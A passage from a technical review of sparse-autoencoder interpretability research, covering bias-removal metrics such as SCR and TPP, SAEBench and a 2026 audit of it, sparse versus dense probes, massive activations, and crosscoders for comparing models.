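Suppose a feature for female pronouns has an average strength of 1.2 in biographies of women and 0.1 in biographies of men, and dᵢ · w is 0.5. Its attribution is 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.1) = 0.55. A feature for the start of a sentence is equally strong in both groups, so its attribution is zero however large dᵢ · w is. SHIFT requires an estimate of how a feature acts through later layers, but here the SAE and the probe are applied to the same layer, so a feature's effect on the probe's output is a product.

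The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before).

A score of 0 means the ablation did not improve the classifier, and 1 means the classifier now matches the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation makes the classifier worse.

### The biography results on this scale

The same formula can express the published Pythia-70M results, including those of methods that don't use an SAE. The unrepaired classifier scored 61.9% on profession and the oracle 93.0%, so there were 31.1 points to gain. SHIFT gained 26.6 of them, CBP 21.4 and the neuron skyline 13.6:

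SHIFT: 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86. CBP: 21.4 / 31.1 = 0.69. Neuron skyline: 13.6 / 31.1 = 0.44.

For worst-group accuracy the gap is much larger, from 24.4% to 91.9%, or 67.5 points.

| Method | Share of the gap closed, profession accuracy | Share of the gap closed, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| CBP | 0.69 | 0.64 |
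| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Every method's share is lower when measured by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy. The neuron skyline's share falls by the largest proportion. CBP's barely changes, so SHIFT's lead over CBP shrinks from 0.17 to 0.12. The feature skyline ties with SHIFT on average accuracy but falls below CBP on worst-group accuracy. However, its published worst-group accuracy is doubtful, and the lowest value consistent with its other scores would raise its share to 0.65, about level with CBP. SCR chooses features in the same way as the feature skyline and reports only average accuracy, so it could give a high score to an SAE even if ablating its features leaves the classifier inaccurate on one group.

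Another weakness of SCR is that it never retrains the head, so a low score can mean either that the gender signal remains or only that the head's offset is misplaced. The offset was probably the problem on Gemma-2-2B, where SHIFT closed only 0.30 of the profession gap before retraining and 1.00 after.

### Making a classifier that is bad in the right way

The score also depends on what the unrepaired probe learned in training. By the equations used earlier for the biography test, a probe's profession accuracy and gender accuracy on the balanced set add up to a + 1/2, where a is its accuracy on the familiar groups. Since a can't exceed 1, the two accuracies average at most 75%, and for a given a, a probe that does better on one must do worse on the other.

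Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. For the professor–nurse pair, the Gemma probes had 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender, which left little room to improve profession accuracy. If the oracle reaches 95%, as it did in the Gemma experiment by Marks and colleagues, the gap between the oracle and the original probe is nine points, so one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.11, compared with 0.03 on Pythia.

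They solved this for Gemma by treating profession, instead of gender, as the unwanted signal. They ablated profession features and measured how much gender accuracy rose. The best SAE raised it from 64% to 83%. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, though the resulting gender classifier would not be useful in practice.

Training settings also affect the probe's bias. With a large batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), the Gemma probe's gender accuracy stayed below 55%. Smaller batches gave a more even mix of the two signals. A high learning rate made the strength and direction of the bias vary from run to run. Karvonen and colleagues therefore averaged over several pairs of classes, choosing pairs for which the biased probe had at least 60% accuracy on both signals. Some pairs come from Amazon reviews, where the intended signal is the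 product category and the unintended one is whether the review is positive.

### From discovery to isolation

The gender probe in step 2 needs gender labels on data where gender and profession are uncorrelated, so SCR gives up SHIFT's two main aims of working without such labels and without anyone knowing the unwanted signal in advance. SCR tests whether an SAE has isolated a known concept in a few removable features, but it does not test whether a person could have discovered an unknown one.

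Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to the original, which ranks features by their attribution to the biased classifier itself and uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of a person to judge them. For each feature, the model was given the five passages that activated the feature most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five words the feature promotes most. It then rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list. Because the model often gave 0 to features that were related, they counted any score of 1 or more as a relation.

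To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where their ratings differed from the judge's. After the revision, Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree 72% of the time. This makes the judge a mediocre substitute for a careful reader, and agreement may be lower on features that were not used to revise the prompt.

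Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues take this as support for the version without a judge, which needs less compute. The correlation is fair support for using that version to rank SAEs, but it is limited evidence because the judge passed most of the features that the gender probe had selected, so the filter often had little to change. Adding the judge also doesn't test whether the method can discover the unwanted signal, because gender is already on the judge's list of concepts.

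### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide, and few datasets have them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label per text, drawn from several classes. It trains one probe for each class, finds the N SAE features that contribute most to that probe, and zeroes them. If the SAE has isolated the class, this should lower the accuracy of that class's probe but not of the others.

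Let Dᵢⱼ be the drop in the accuracy of the probe for class j after ablating the features for class i. Then

TPP = (average of Dᵢⱼ where i = j) − (average of Dᵢⱼ where i ≠ j).

Here is an example with invented drops, in percentage points:

| Features ablated | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| architect | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| dentist | 6 | 2 | 25 |

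The three drops on the diagonal average 25 points and the other six average 3, so the score is 0.22. If every ablation damaged all three probes equally, the score would be zero, however severe the damage. The papers print the formula as accuracy after minus accuracy before, which would give a good SAE a negative score. Their reported scores are positive, so they must have computed accuracy before minus accuracy after. The 2024 version also took maxima where later work takes averages.

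TPP has no ambiguous set and no bad classifier, so it is further from the original problem than SCR is. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that an SAE with random, untrained weights did fairly well on TPP when no judge filtered the features. About 9,000 of its features were active at once, nearly four times the number of coordinates in Gemma's activations. With that many active features, some sets will align with a probe by chance.

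### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines SCR and TPP with six other measures and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. The SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and cover seven designs and three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features). For SCR, the benchmark averages over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. It uses the version without a judge, and the main results come from ablating 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect realistically.

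The Matryoshka SAE scored best on both SCR and TPP, at least when between 40 and 200 features were active per token. Its training requires the first few thousand features to reconstruct the activations on their own, and requires the same of a larger group that contains them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This favors general features, such as one for female pronouns, over many narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best alternatives, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have picked a different design. The original ReLU design, which resembles the SAEs that SHIFT used on Pythia-70M, came last on both scores.

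Larger dictionaries usually scored worse on SCR, and the decline continued in public SAEs for Gemma with up to a million features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. If "female pronoun" splits into separate features for "she", "her" and "herself" in different contexts, 20 ablations may no longer cover the concept. But ablating more features didn't generally remove the disadvantage, so the fixed number of ablations doesn't fully explain it. Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved with size, and ReLU SAEs also improved, though from very low scores.

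There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. Matryoshka SAEs did not show their SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent professions and similar concepts less clearly. Also, SAEs trained on a language model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model, Pythia-1B. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, since probes on the random model are less accurate. On SCR, the SAEs trained on the finished model scored higher, as expected.

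*SAEBench* provides little evidence on whether SAEs beat simpler methods at this task. Its charts include one alternative throughout, principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations by the directions along which they vary most. PCA is useful for testing whether any set of directions would work, but nobody proposes it as a way to remove gender from a classifier. The benchmark has no entries for word deletion, CBP or LEACE, although its formula could score them. For example, at the layer that the original biography classifier reads, deleting gendered words and training a new probe closes (86.5 − 61.9) / 31.1 = 0.79 of the gap. A high SCR score therefore shows that one SAE is better than another, but not whether to use an SAE at all.

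### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, tested that benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He repeated six of its evaluations on the same SAE, ran them on SAEs at different points in training, and applied them to artificial data where the right answer is known. He concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between runs is noise. For a difference between two SAEs, each scored once, to be reliable at the usual 95% level, it has to exceed about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five runs. The factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

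| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

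A single run of TPP with 10 features is nearly useless, because the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. SCR with 10 features is more reliable, because a difference of 0.03 is small next to the margins of 30–40% that Karvonen and colleagues reported between Matryoshka SAEs and other designs. Averaging several runs would also reduce the noise, so noise alone would not be a reason to abandon SCR.

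Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, two with the Matryoshka design and two with the simpler BatchTopK design, and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs as training continued. With 10 features ablated, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

In the 2024 paper, SCR instead rose on average during training, reaching 85% of its final value in the first tenth, and the paper used this rise as a sanity check. The two findings may be compatible. The 2024 paper's SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens, while Chanin's slopes leave out the first 100 million, so the score could rise quickly and then decline slowly.

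A falling score doesn't prove that the score measures something other than quality, though Chanin treats it as proof. An SAE can improve its reconstruction while splitting its concepts into more pieces, as larger SAEs seem to do, which should lower a measure of isolation. The training curves alone can't show whether the score is bad or the SAE is getting worse at isolating concepts.

A comparison of similar SAEs provides stronger evidence against SCR. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differ in one setting, using three random seeds for each. For SCR with 10 features, the choice of variant accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. The rest came from the training seed and from when he took the measurement. A different variant scored highest with each seed, but that would happen about 38% of the time by chance, so the 9% is better evidence. Most other measures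 also failed to separate the variants clearly. Only seven of 34 did so: four of reconstruction, two of sparse probing and one from RAVEL.

A program builds the artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, some of which are active only when others are. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He then computed the rank correlation between this match and each benchmark score, which is +1 if the score puts the SAEs in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. An SAE this small can learn only roughly the 4,096 most common directions, so the rarer ones serve as a control and should show no correlation.

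| Evaluation | 10 features ablated | 100 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common directions | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare directions (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

With 500 features ablated, SCR tends to score worse SAEs higher. With 10, it mostly ranks them correctly, but a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions, still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The fixed number of ablations is a likely cause. A perfect SAE may hold the unwanted concept in a single feature, so the other nine or 499 ablations can only remove features the classifier needs. If an SAE spreads the concept over many features, more of the ablations can help remove it. TPP has a different fault, since its scores correlate more strongly with quality on directions that the SAEs aren't expected to contain than on directions that they are.

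Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, and the correlation for SCR with 10 features was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. He regards this swing as a serious failure, but it is only a modest reason for doubt because each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five items, swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking already lowers the correlation to 0.9.

SCR's correlation with the ground truth depended on the batch size of the biased probe. It was 0.72 for a batch size of 8, 0.79 for the default of 16, 0.70 for 32 and 0.54 for 64. These figures come from a single random draw of the test tasks, so they aren't directly comparable to the correlations in the table, which average over three draws. A researcher who raised the batch size above the default to save time would get a noticeably less reliable score without any warning.

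### Which scores survive

Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, sparse probing, automatic interpretability ratings and the disentanglement score from RAVEL. He advises against SCR, TPP and the two other RAVEL scores. His favorite is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Excluding the control tasks, sparse probing scores on the artificial data had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true match.

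Sparse probing can't replace SCR, however, as one of Chanin's own controls shows. He shuffled the dictionary directions of a working SAE, so that each feature was still active on the right tokens but pointed the wrong way. Sparse probing gave the shuffled SAE 0.857 and the intact one 0.858, while SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. Sparse probing uses only the strengths of the features, but SHIFT also depends on their directions. With shuffled directions, SHIFT would subtract the wrong things, and the recommended sparse-probing score would not reveal it.

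RAVEL's disentanglement score did detect the shuffling, falling from 0.697 to 0.290, so it is the closest remaining substitute. It tests whether changing some features can make a language model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. However, the benchmark's version runs only on Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin couldn't check the score against known answers because artificial activations contain no facts about cities. His study of training also used only Gemma-2-2B.

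The audit concerns the use of SCR to rank SAEs, so it doesn't affect the original biography result. But it does mean that a slightly higher SCR score is weaker evidence that a new SAE design would make SHIFT work better. Large differences between designs are still some evidence if they are measured with 20 or fewer ablations and several seeds.

Both scores remained in use after the audit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the SAE scores of language models trained for five generations on text written by the previous generation with those of models trained on real text. Gupte and colleagues relied mainly on sparse probing and used SCR and TPP as supporting evidence, without citing the audit. On Pythia-160M, SCR was mostly lower for the models trained on generated text, while the difference in TPP stayed near zero or changed sign.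 On Gemma-2-2B, TPP changed sign between layers and generations. They interpret the disagreement as a sign that the measures capture different properties of an SAE. For TPP with few ablations, noise of the size Chanin measured could cause the same sign changes.

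## Probes on sparse features against probes on raw activations

Chanin's audit found sparse probing to be one of the better ways to rank SAEs. But ranking SAEs doesn't show whether a probe on SAE features is better than a dense probe, which takes the raw activation. Researchers had reason to hope the SAE probe would be better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn an unintended signal.

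### Building a sparse probe

The first step is to choose k features from the dictionary, and the second is to fit logistic regression to the strengths of those features alone. One way to choose them is by the difference in class means:

difference for feature i = |average strength of i in class 1 − average strength of i in class 0|.

Another rule ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is active reduces uncertainty about the label. This ranking can disagree with the ranking by difference in means. Suppose the classes are equal in size and two features, A and B, are never active in class 0. In class 1, A has strength 40 on 10% of the examples and is inactive on the rest, while B has strength 1 on all of them. The difference in means is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the first rule ranks A higher. The mutual information is about 0.05 bits for A and 1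 bit for B, so the second rule ranks B higher, and B by itself is enough to classify every example correctly.

Sparse probes were expected to help most when the training data are poor. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 coordinates, so a dense probe trained on 100 examples has many more weights than examples. Many settings of those weights fit the labels perfectly, and some rely on coincidences. A sparse probe with 16 weights can fit fewer coincidences, and should be less able to memorize wrong labels or the peculiarities of a few examples from a rare class. If its features represent the intended concept, it should also still work when other properties of the text change.

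There are also reasons to expect sparse probes to do worse than probes on raw activations. An SAE doesn't reproduce activations exactly, so the sparse probe starts with less information. Choosing 16 features from a dictionary of a million also adds a risk of overfitting, because some features will match the labels in a small training set by luck.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks include recognizing front-page headlines, basketball players, spam, place names in Manhattan, and pairs of sentences where the first implies the second. Most experiments used the activation of each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where probes on raw activations worked best on average.

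The sparse probes used 16 or 128 features, chosen by the difference in class means, from public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. There were five baselines on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the main principal components
- nearest neighbors, which assigns the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
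- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random class 1 example above a random class 0 example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test data would reward whichever method had more attempts. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a practitioner with a toolbox of methods, who picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data and then uses it on new data. They did this with and without SAE probes in the toolbox:

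gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them.

The gain can be negative. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on test data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on test data.

This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. When the training labels were wrong or the test texts came from a different distribution, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression.

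| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | toolbox | chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC slightly lower |
| Few data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolbox | no average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in class 1 | toolbox | no average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | direct | no average gain at any noise level |
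| Changed texts | eight datasets with altered test texts | direct | often worse than logistic regression |

The simulated practitioners chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in the harder conditions, but this didn't help on average. With very few examples, many methods tied with perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favor of the SAE probe. The result for the smallest training sets is therefore closer to a direct comparison of the methods than to a test of choosing between them by validation score.

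Adding several SAE probes also creates more chances to pick one that scored well on the validation data by chance. This can't explain the whole result, because dense logistic regression also had the higher average in direct comparisons under every condition. And the SAEs and k were chosen using test scores from the ordinary condition, which slightly favored the SAE probes. The overall result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B in the first four conditions, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

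Across eight SAE designs trained on Gemma-2-2B, newer ones had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

A reader of the researchers' blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even a perfect SAE might score lower than a dense probe. The model may represent the relevant concept at a layer other than 20, or the task may combine more concepts than k allows. A dense probe can compensate by adding up many weakly related signals. The objection is fair, and the experiments partly support it, since scores rose with more features on nearly all the datasets. It weakens the result as evidence that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts, but it doesn't help someone choose between the two kinds of probe when they need a working classifier.

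### When the test texts change

The last condition is the closest to the case of two classifiers that agree until conditions change. In the first four, the test data come from the same source as the training data and share its shortcuts, so relying on a shortcut does not lower a probe's score. These shortcuts can be strong. In each of three AG News topic-classification tasks, one feature that Kantamneni and colleagues link to text length had an AUC of about 0.99.

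For the changed texts, they used existing harder versions of two language tasks, translated the test texts of three others, and altered three tasks about historical figures, for example by substituting cartoon characters. They then investigated why SAE probes did badly.

If the probes relied on irrelevant features, removing those features should help. For three of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the top eight features and o1 ranked them by relevance to the task. This resembles the second step of SHIFT, with a language model as the judge. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, which was small compared with what the probes had lost when the texts changed. In the third task, recognizing politicians, pruning did not help, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the task needs all eight features.

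A better explanation is that some relevant features are narrower than their descriptions. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The top feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms or parlors, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. A person reviewing features for SHIFT would have approved it, since nothing in the description or the English examples suggests a problem.

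The judge's ranking also failed on a feature for laboratory equipment, which had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65. The judge ranked it last, which seems sensible for a task about living rooms. Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate why it scored highest, but the result may reflect another shortcut in the test data.

### Finding shortcuts and wrong labels

A list of features is easier to read than the 3,584 weights of a probe on raw activations, so SAE probes might still be useful for finding problems in data. Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases where SAEs seemed to help, but they got similar results without SAEs.

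The first was a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature separated them with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space, so a probe at the last token could tell them apart without using anything else in the text. To see whether a dense probe would reveal the same problem, the researchers ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of the Pile and found that most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

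This baseline needs no SAE or extra labels to identify what a classifier relies on. However, a dense probe gives each token only one score, so if punctuation were the second or third most important signal, the top of the list might not show it. An SAE probe has a separate weight for each feature. *Takeaways* also says that the SAE route was considerably easier in practice, because public tools already provide descriptions and examples for each feature.

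The second case was CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Dense logistic regression flagged that sentence too. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with 13%, so some of the extra disagreement may be errors by the models.

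The SAE methods had one apparent advantage here. Measured against the majority vote, the single feature, a probe on 128 features and dense logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst.

That advantage doesn't show that the feature is the better judge of grammar, because a classifier can score higher on those sentences simply by fitting the original labels less closely. With two classes, a classifier that reproduces the original labels perfectly scores 0% there, while a coin flip scores 50%. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the feature must also have done worse than logistic regression on the other 75% of sentences. It could still be useful for flagging sentences for a person to check.

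### Reading one token or all of them

Researchers at Anthropic (Bricken and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used every token instead of only the last, taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text (max-pooling). If the word "she" occurs only once in a biography, max-pooling still records a pronoun feature at full strength, while the activation at the last token may contain little information about the pronoun.

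For the dense baseline they did the same with each coordinate of the activation. This is a weak baseline because a single coordinate usually mixes several concepts, so its highest value has no clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that dense probes work poorly this way. They built a better one with attention, which learns which tokens to use. With xₜ as the activation at token t,

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + … + a_T(x_T · v), where aₜ = e^(xₜ · q) / (e^(x₁ · q) + … + e^(x_T · q)).

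The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for class 1. If q points toward what pronouns have in common and v toward what distinguishes "she" from "he", the probe can find one pronoun in a long text.

| SAE probe | Dense probe | Share of datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| max-pooled | last token | 19.6% |
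| last token or max-pooled | last token or attention | 8.7% |

In the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose which version of each type of probe to use. Most of the SAE probes' gain from pooling disappeared once the dense probes could use pooling too. The counts behind these percentages are small. The paper reports 60 datasets, but the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 60. They do match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If 46 is the right count, the better baseline reversed the result on only five datasets.

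### Classifiers built on SAE features

Some studies report better results for SAE features. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers on SAE features beat classifiers on dense activations on safety-related datasets. They pooled over all tokens, used a fixed threshold to mark each feature as active or inactive, and kept the entire dictionary instead of choosing k features.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and compare Gallifant and colleagues' result with Kantamneni and colleagues'. Gallifant and colleagues' dense baselines used only the last token, so their claim is that SAE features from a whole text beat an activation from its end. That can be true even if SAE features have no consistent advantage over the best dense probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling can't fully explain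 the different results, since both studies examined it. The studies also differ in their models, data, feature selection and classifiers, and only an experiment that matched all of these could show which difference matters. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one difference by converting their pooled features to "active" or "inactive", which made the probes worse.

Other positive results come from work with a different goal. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) aim to explain an existing classifier, so accuracy on new data isn't their main measure. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's own answers from a small group of features, and it penalizes features that are active on too many texts.

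They tested it on Pythia models fine-tuned to sort news articles or film reviews, with about 20 features per model. For Pythia-1B on AG News, ablating one feature changed the model's answer on average 33.2% of the time on texts where that feature was active. The figure was 0.9% with an ordinary TopK SAE and 12.2% with ConceptSHAP, an older method for extracting concepts.

Part of this difference probably comes from how many features are active at once. Le Bail and colleagues rebuilt the activation from the selected features alone. Judging by their activation rates, fewer than two of the 20 ClassifSAE features are active on an average text, compared with between three and four for the ordinary SAE. Removing an active ClassifSAE feature therefore removes a larger share of the rebuilt activation. The method gives a short list of influential features, which helps identify what a classifier uses.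 The study has no dense probe, so it isn't evidence that SAE features make a better classifier than one.

### Massive activations

SAE probes may underperform because of a correctable problem in how the SAEs are trained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined one possible problem. In many language models, a few activation coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction.

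An SAE has to reconstruct that direction but can do so with many different sets of features, so SAEs that differ only in their random starting point reconstruct it differently. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a TopK SAE by how much ablating each one harms the language model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

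The correction removes the dominant direction before SAE training and adds it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappear in another SAE rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The effect on sparse probes was tiny. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four tasks (two on sentiment, one on emotion and one on news topics) using features chosen by mutual information and averaged over up to 64 tokens. These are the average accuracies for five of the eight models:

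| Model | Dense probe | 20 SAE features | 20 features, corrected SAE | 100 SAE features | 20 random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 75.1% | 74.8% | 79.0% | 47.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 83.9% | 47.1% |

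Across eight models, the correction changed the average by less than one point. Dense probes beat probes on 20 features by 4.9 to 7.3 points, and probes on 100 features by 1.0 to 4.2 points. The chosen features are much better than random ones, so the SAEs have learned something relevant to the tasks.

The correction matters little here because the dominant direction contains almost no information about the labels. Removing that direction from the raw activations left the dense probes' accuracy nearly unchanged, and a probe on that direction alone reached only 38% to 40% accuracy. Features that reconstruct the direction therefore rarely have high mutual information with a label.

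Ranking features by the effect of ablating them, as SHIFT does, is more exposed to the problem. Delisle and Tan tried to switch Pythia-1.4B's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. This never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked 31.9% of the time once they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction.

However, this gives little reason to doubt the original SHIFT scores. Marks and colleagues trained their Pythia-70M SAEs with a penalty on total feature strength, and SAEs trained with such a penalty had highly reproducible top features in every model where Delisle and Tan tested them. The problem also didn't appear in Gemma-2-2B with any SAE design they tested. Someone who ran SHIFT with TopK SAEs on a model such as GPT-2 or Qwen-2.5-7B would have more reason to apply the correction.

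### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on a task with more practical importance, detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. They trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B on 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get the model to comply. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count.

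They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data. A probe that had learned to recognize the training jailbreaks instead of harmful intent would do badly on these.

- Dense probes were nearly perfect, including on the new requests.
- A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- About 20 features were enough for the training data and for similar test data, but did distinctly worse on the new requests.
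- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probes.

They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new requests. That probe wasn't limited to a few features, so the SAE must have lost some of the information that makes the original dense probe work.

SAEs did help clean the data. The harmful and harmless training requests came from different collections, and the SAE probes quickly revealed formatting differences, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. Smith and colleagues think they could have found these differences without SAEs, given more time. They removed the differences before comparing the probes, and note that this slightly favors the dense probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

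Smith and colleagues concluded from several negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and they gave lower priority to research on improving them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior. Google continued some work on SAEs and also published Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, a newer collection of SAEs that several of the same researchers worked on.

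### What sparse probing leaves out

In response to the DeepMind results, Marks argued that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs because it tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. They might not, even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, replied that a large gap on a task that matters still counts against SAEs. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts, or the SAEs failed to find it.

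Marks considers a test fair if a person approves or rejects features based on their understanding of them, as in SHIFT. Without that judgement, a sparse probe trained on the ambiguous biographies would probably select pronoun features first, and limiting it to 16 features wouldn't discourage this. Of the experiments above, only o1's pruning included such a judgement, and it covered three tasks.

Marks also thinks SHIFT is valuable mainly because it can remove a known unwanted signal without labelled data that isolate it, rather than because it can discover one. He concedes that the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. Another participant in the discussion questioned whether such data would ever be unavailable, since people with the resources for a serious interpretability effort could put the same effort into collecting them. That objection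 holds for the biographies, but not for tasks where people can't supply the labels.

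## Comparing two models directly, and unwanted signals that are not words

In the formal problem, an investigator has two classifiers, but the biography experiment used only one. Model diffing looks for differences between two networks, usually by comparing their activations and sometimes only the text they generate.

A comparison of activations would find nothing in the biography task, because every head receives the same averaged activation m. If two heads have weights w₁ and w₂ and offsets b₁ and b₂, their scores differ by

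(w₁ − w₂) · m + b₁ − b₂.

After putting the two heads on a common scale, an investigator could rank the SAE features at that layer by each feature's average strength times the overlap between its direction and w₁ − w₂. A "hospital" feature that both heads weight equally would score zero, but someone would still have to judge which of the remaining features fit the task. Two separately trained networks are harder to compare because their activations also differ.

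### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two networks, A and B, as they process the same text. Each feature has a single strength fᵢ but two directions, one for each network. Leaving out the biases and errors,

activation of A = f₁d₁ᴬ + … + fₙdₙᴬ, and activation of B = f₁d₁ᴮ + … + fₙdₙᴮ.

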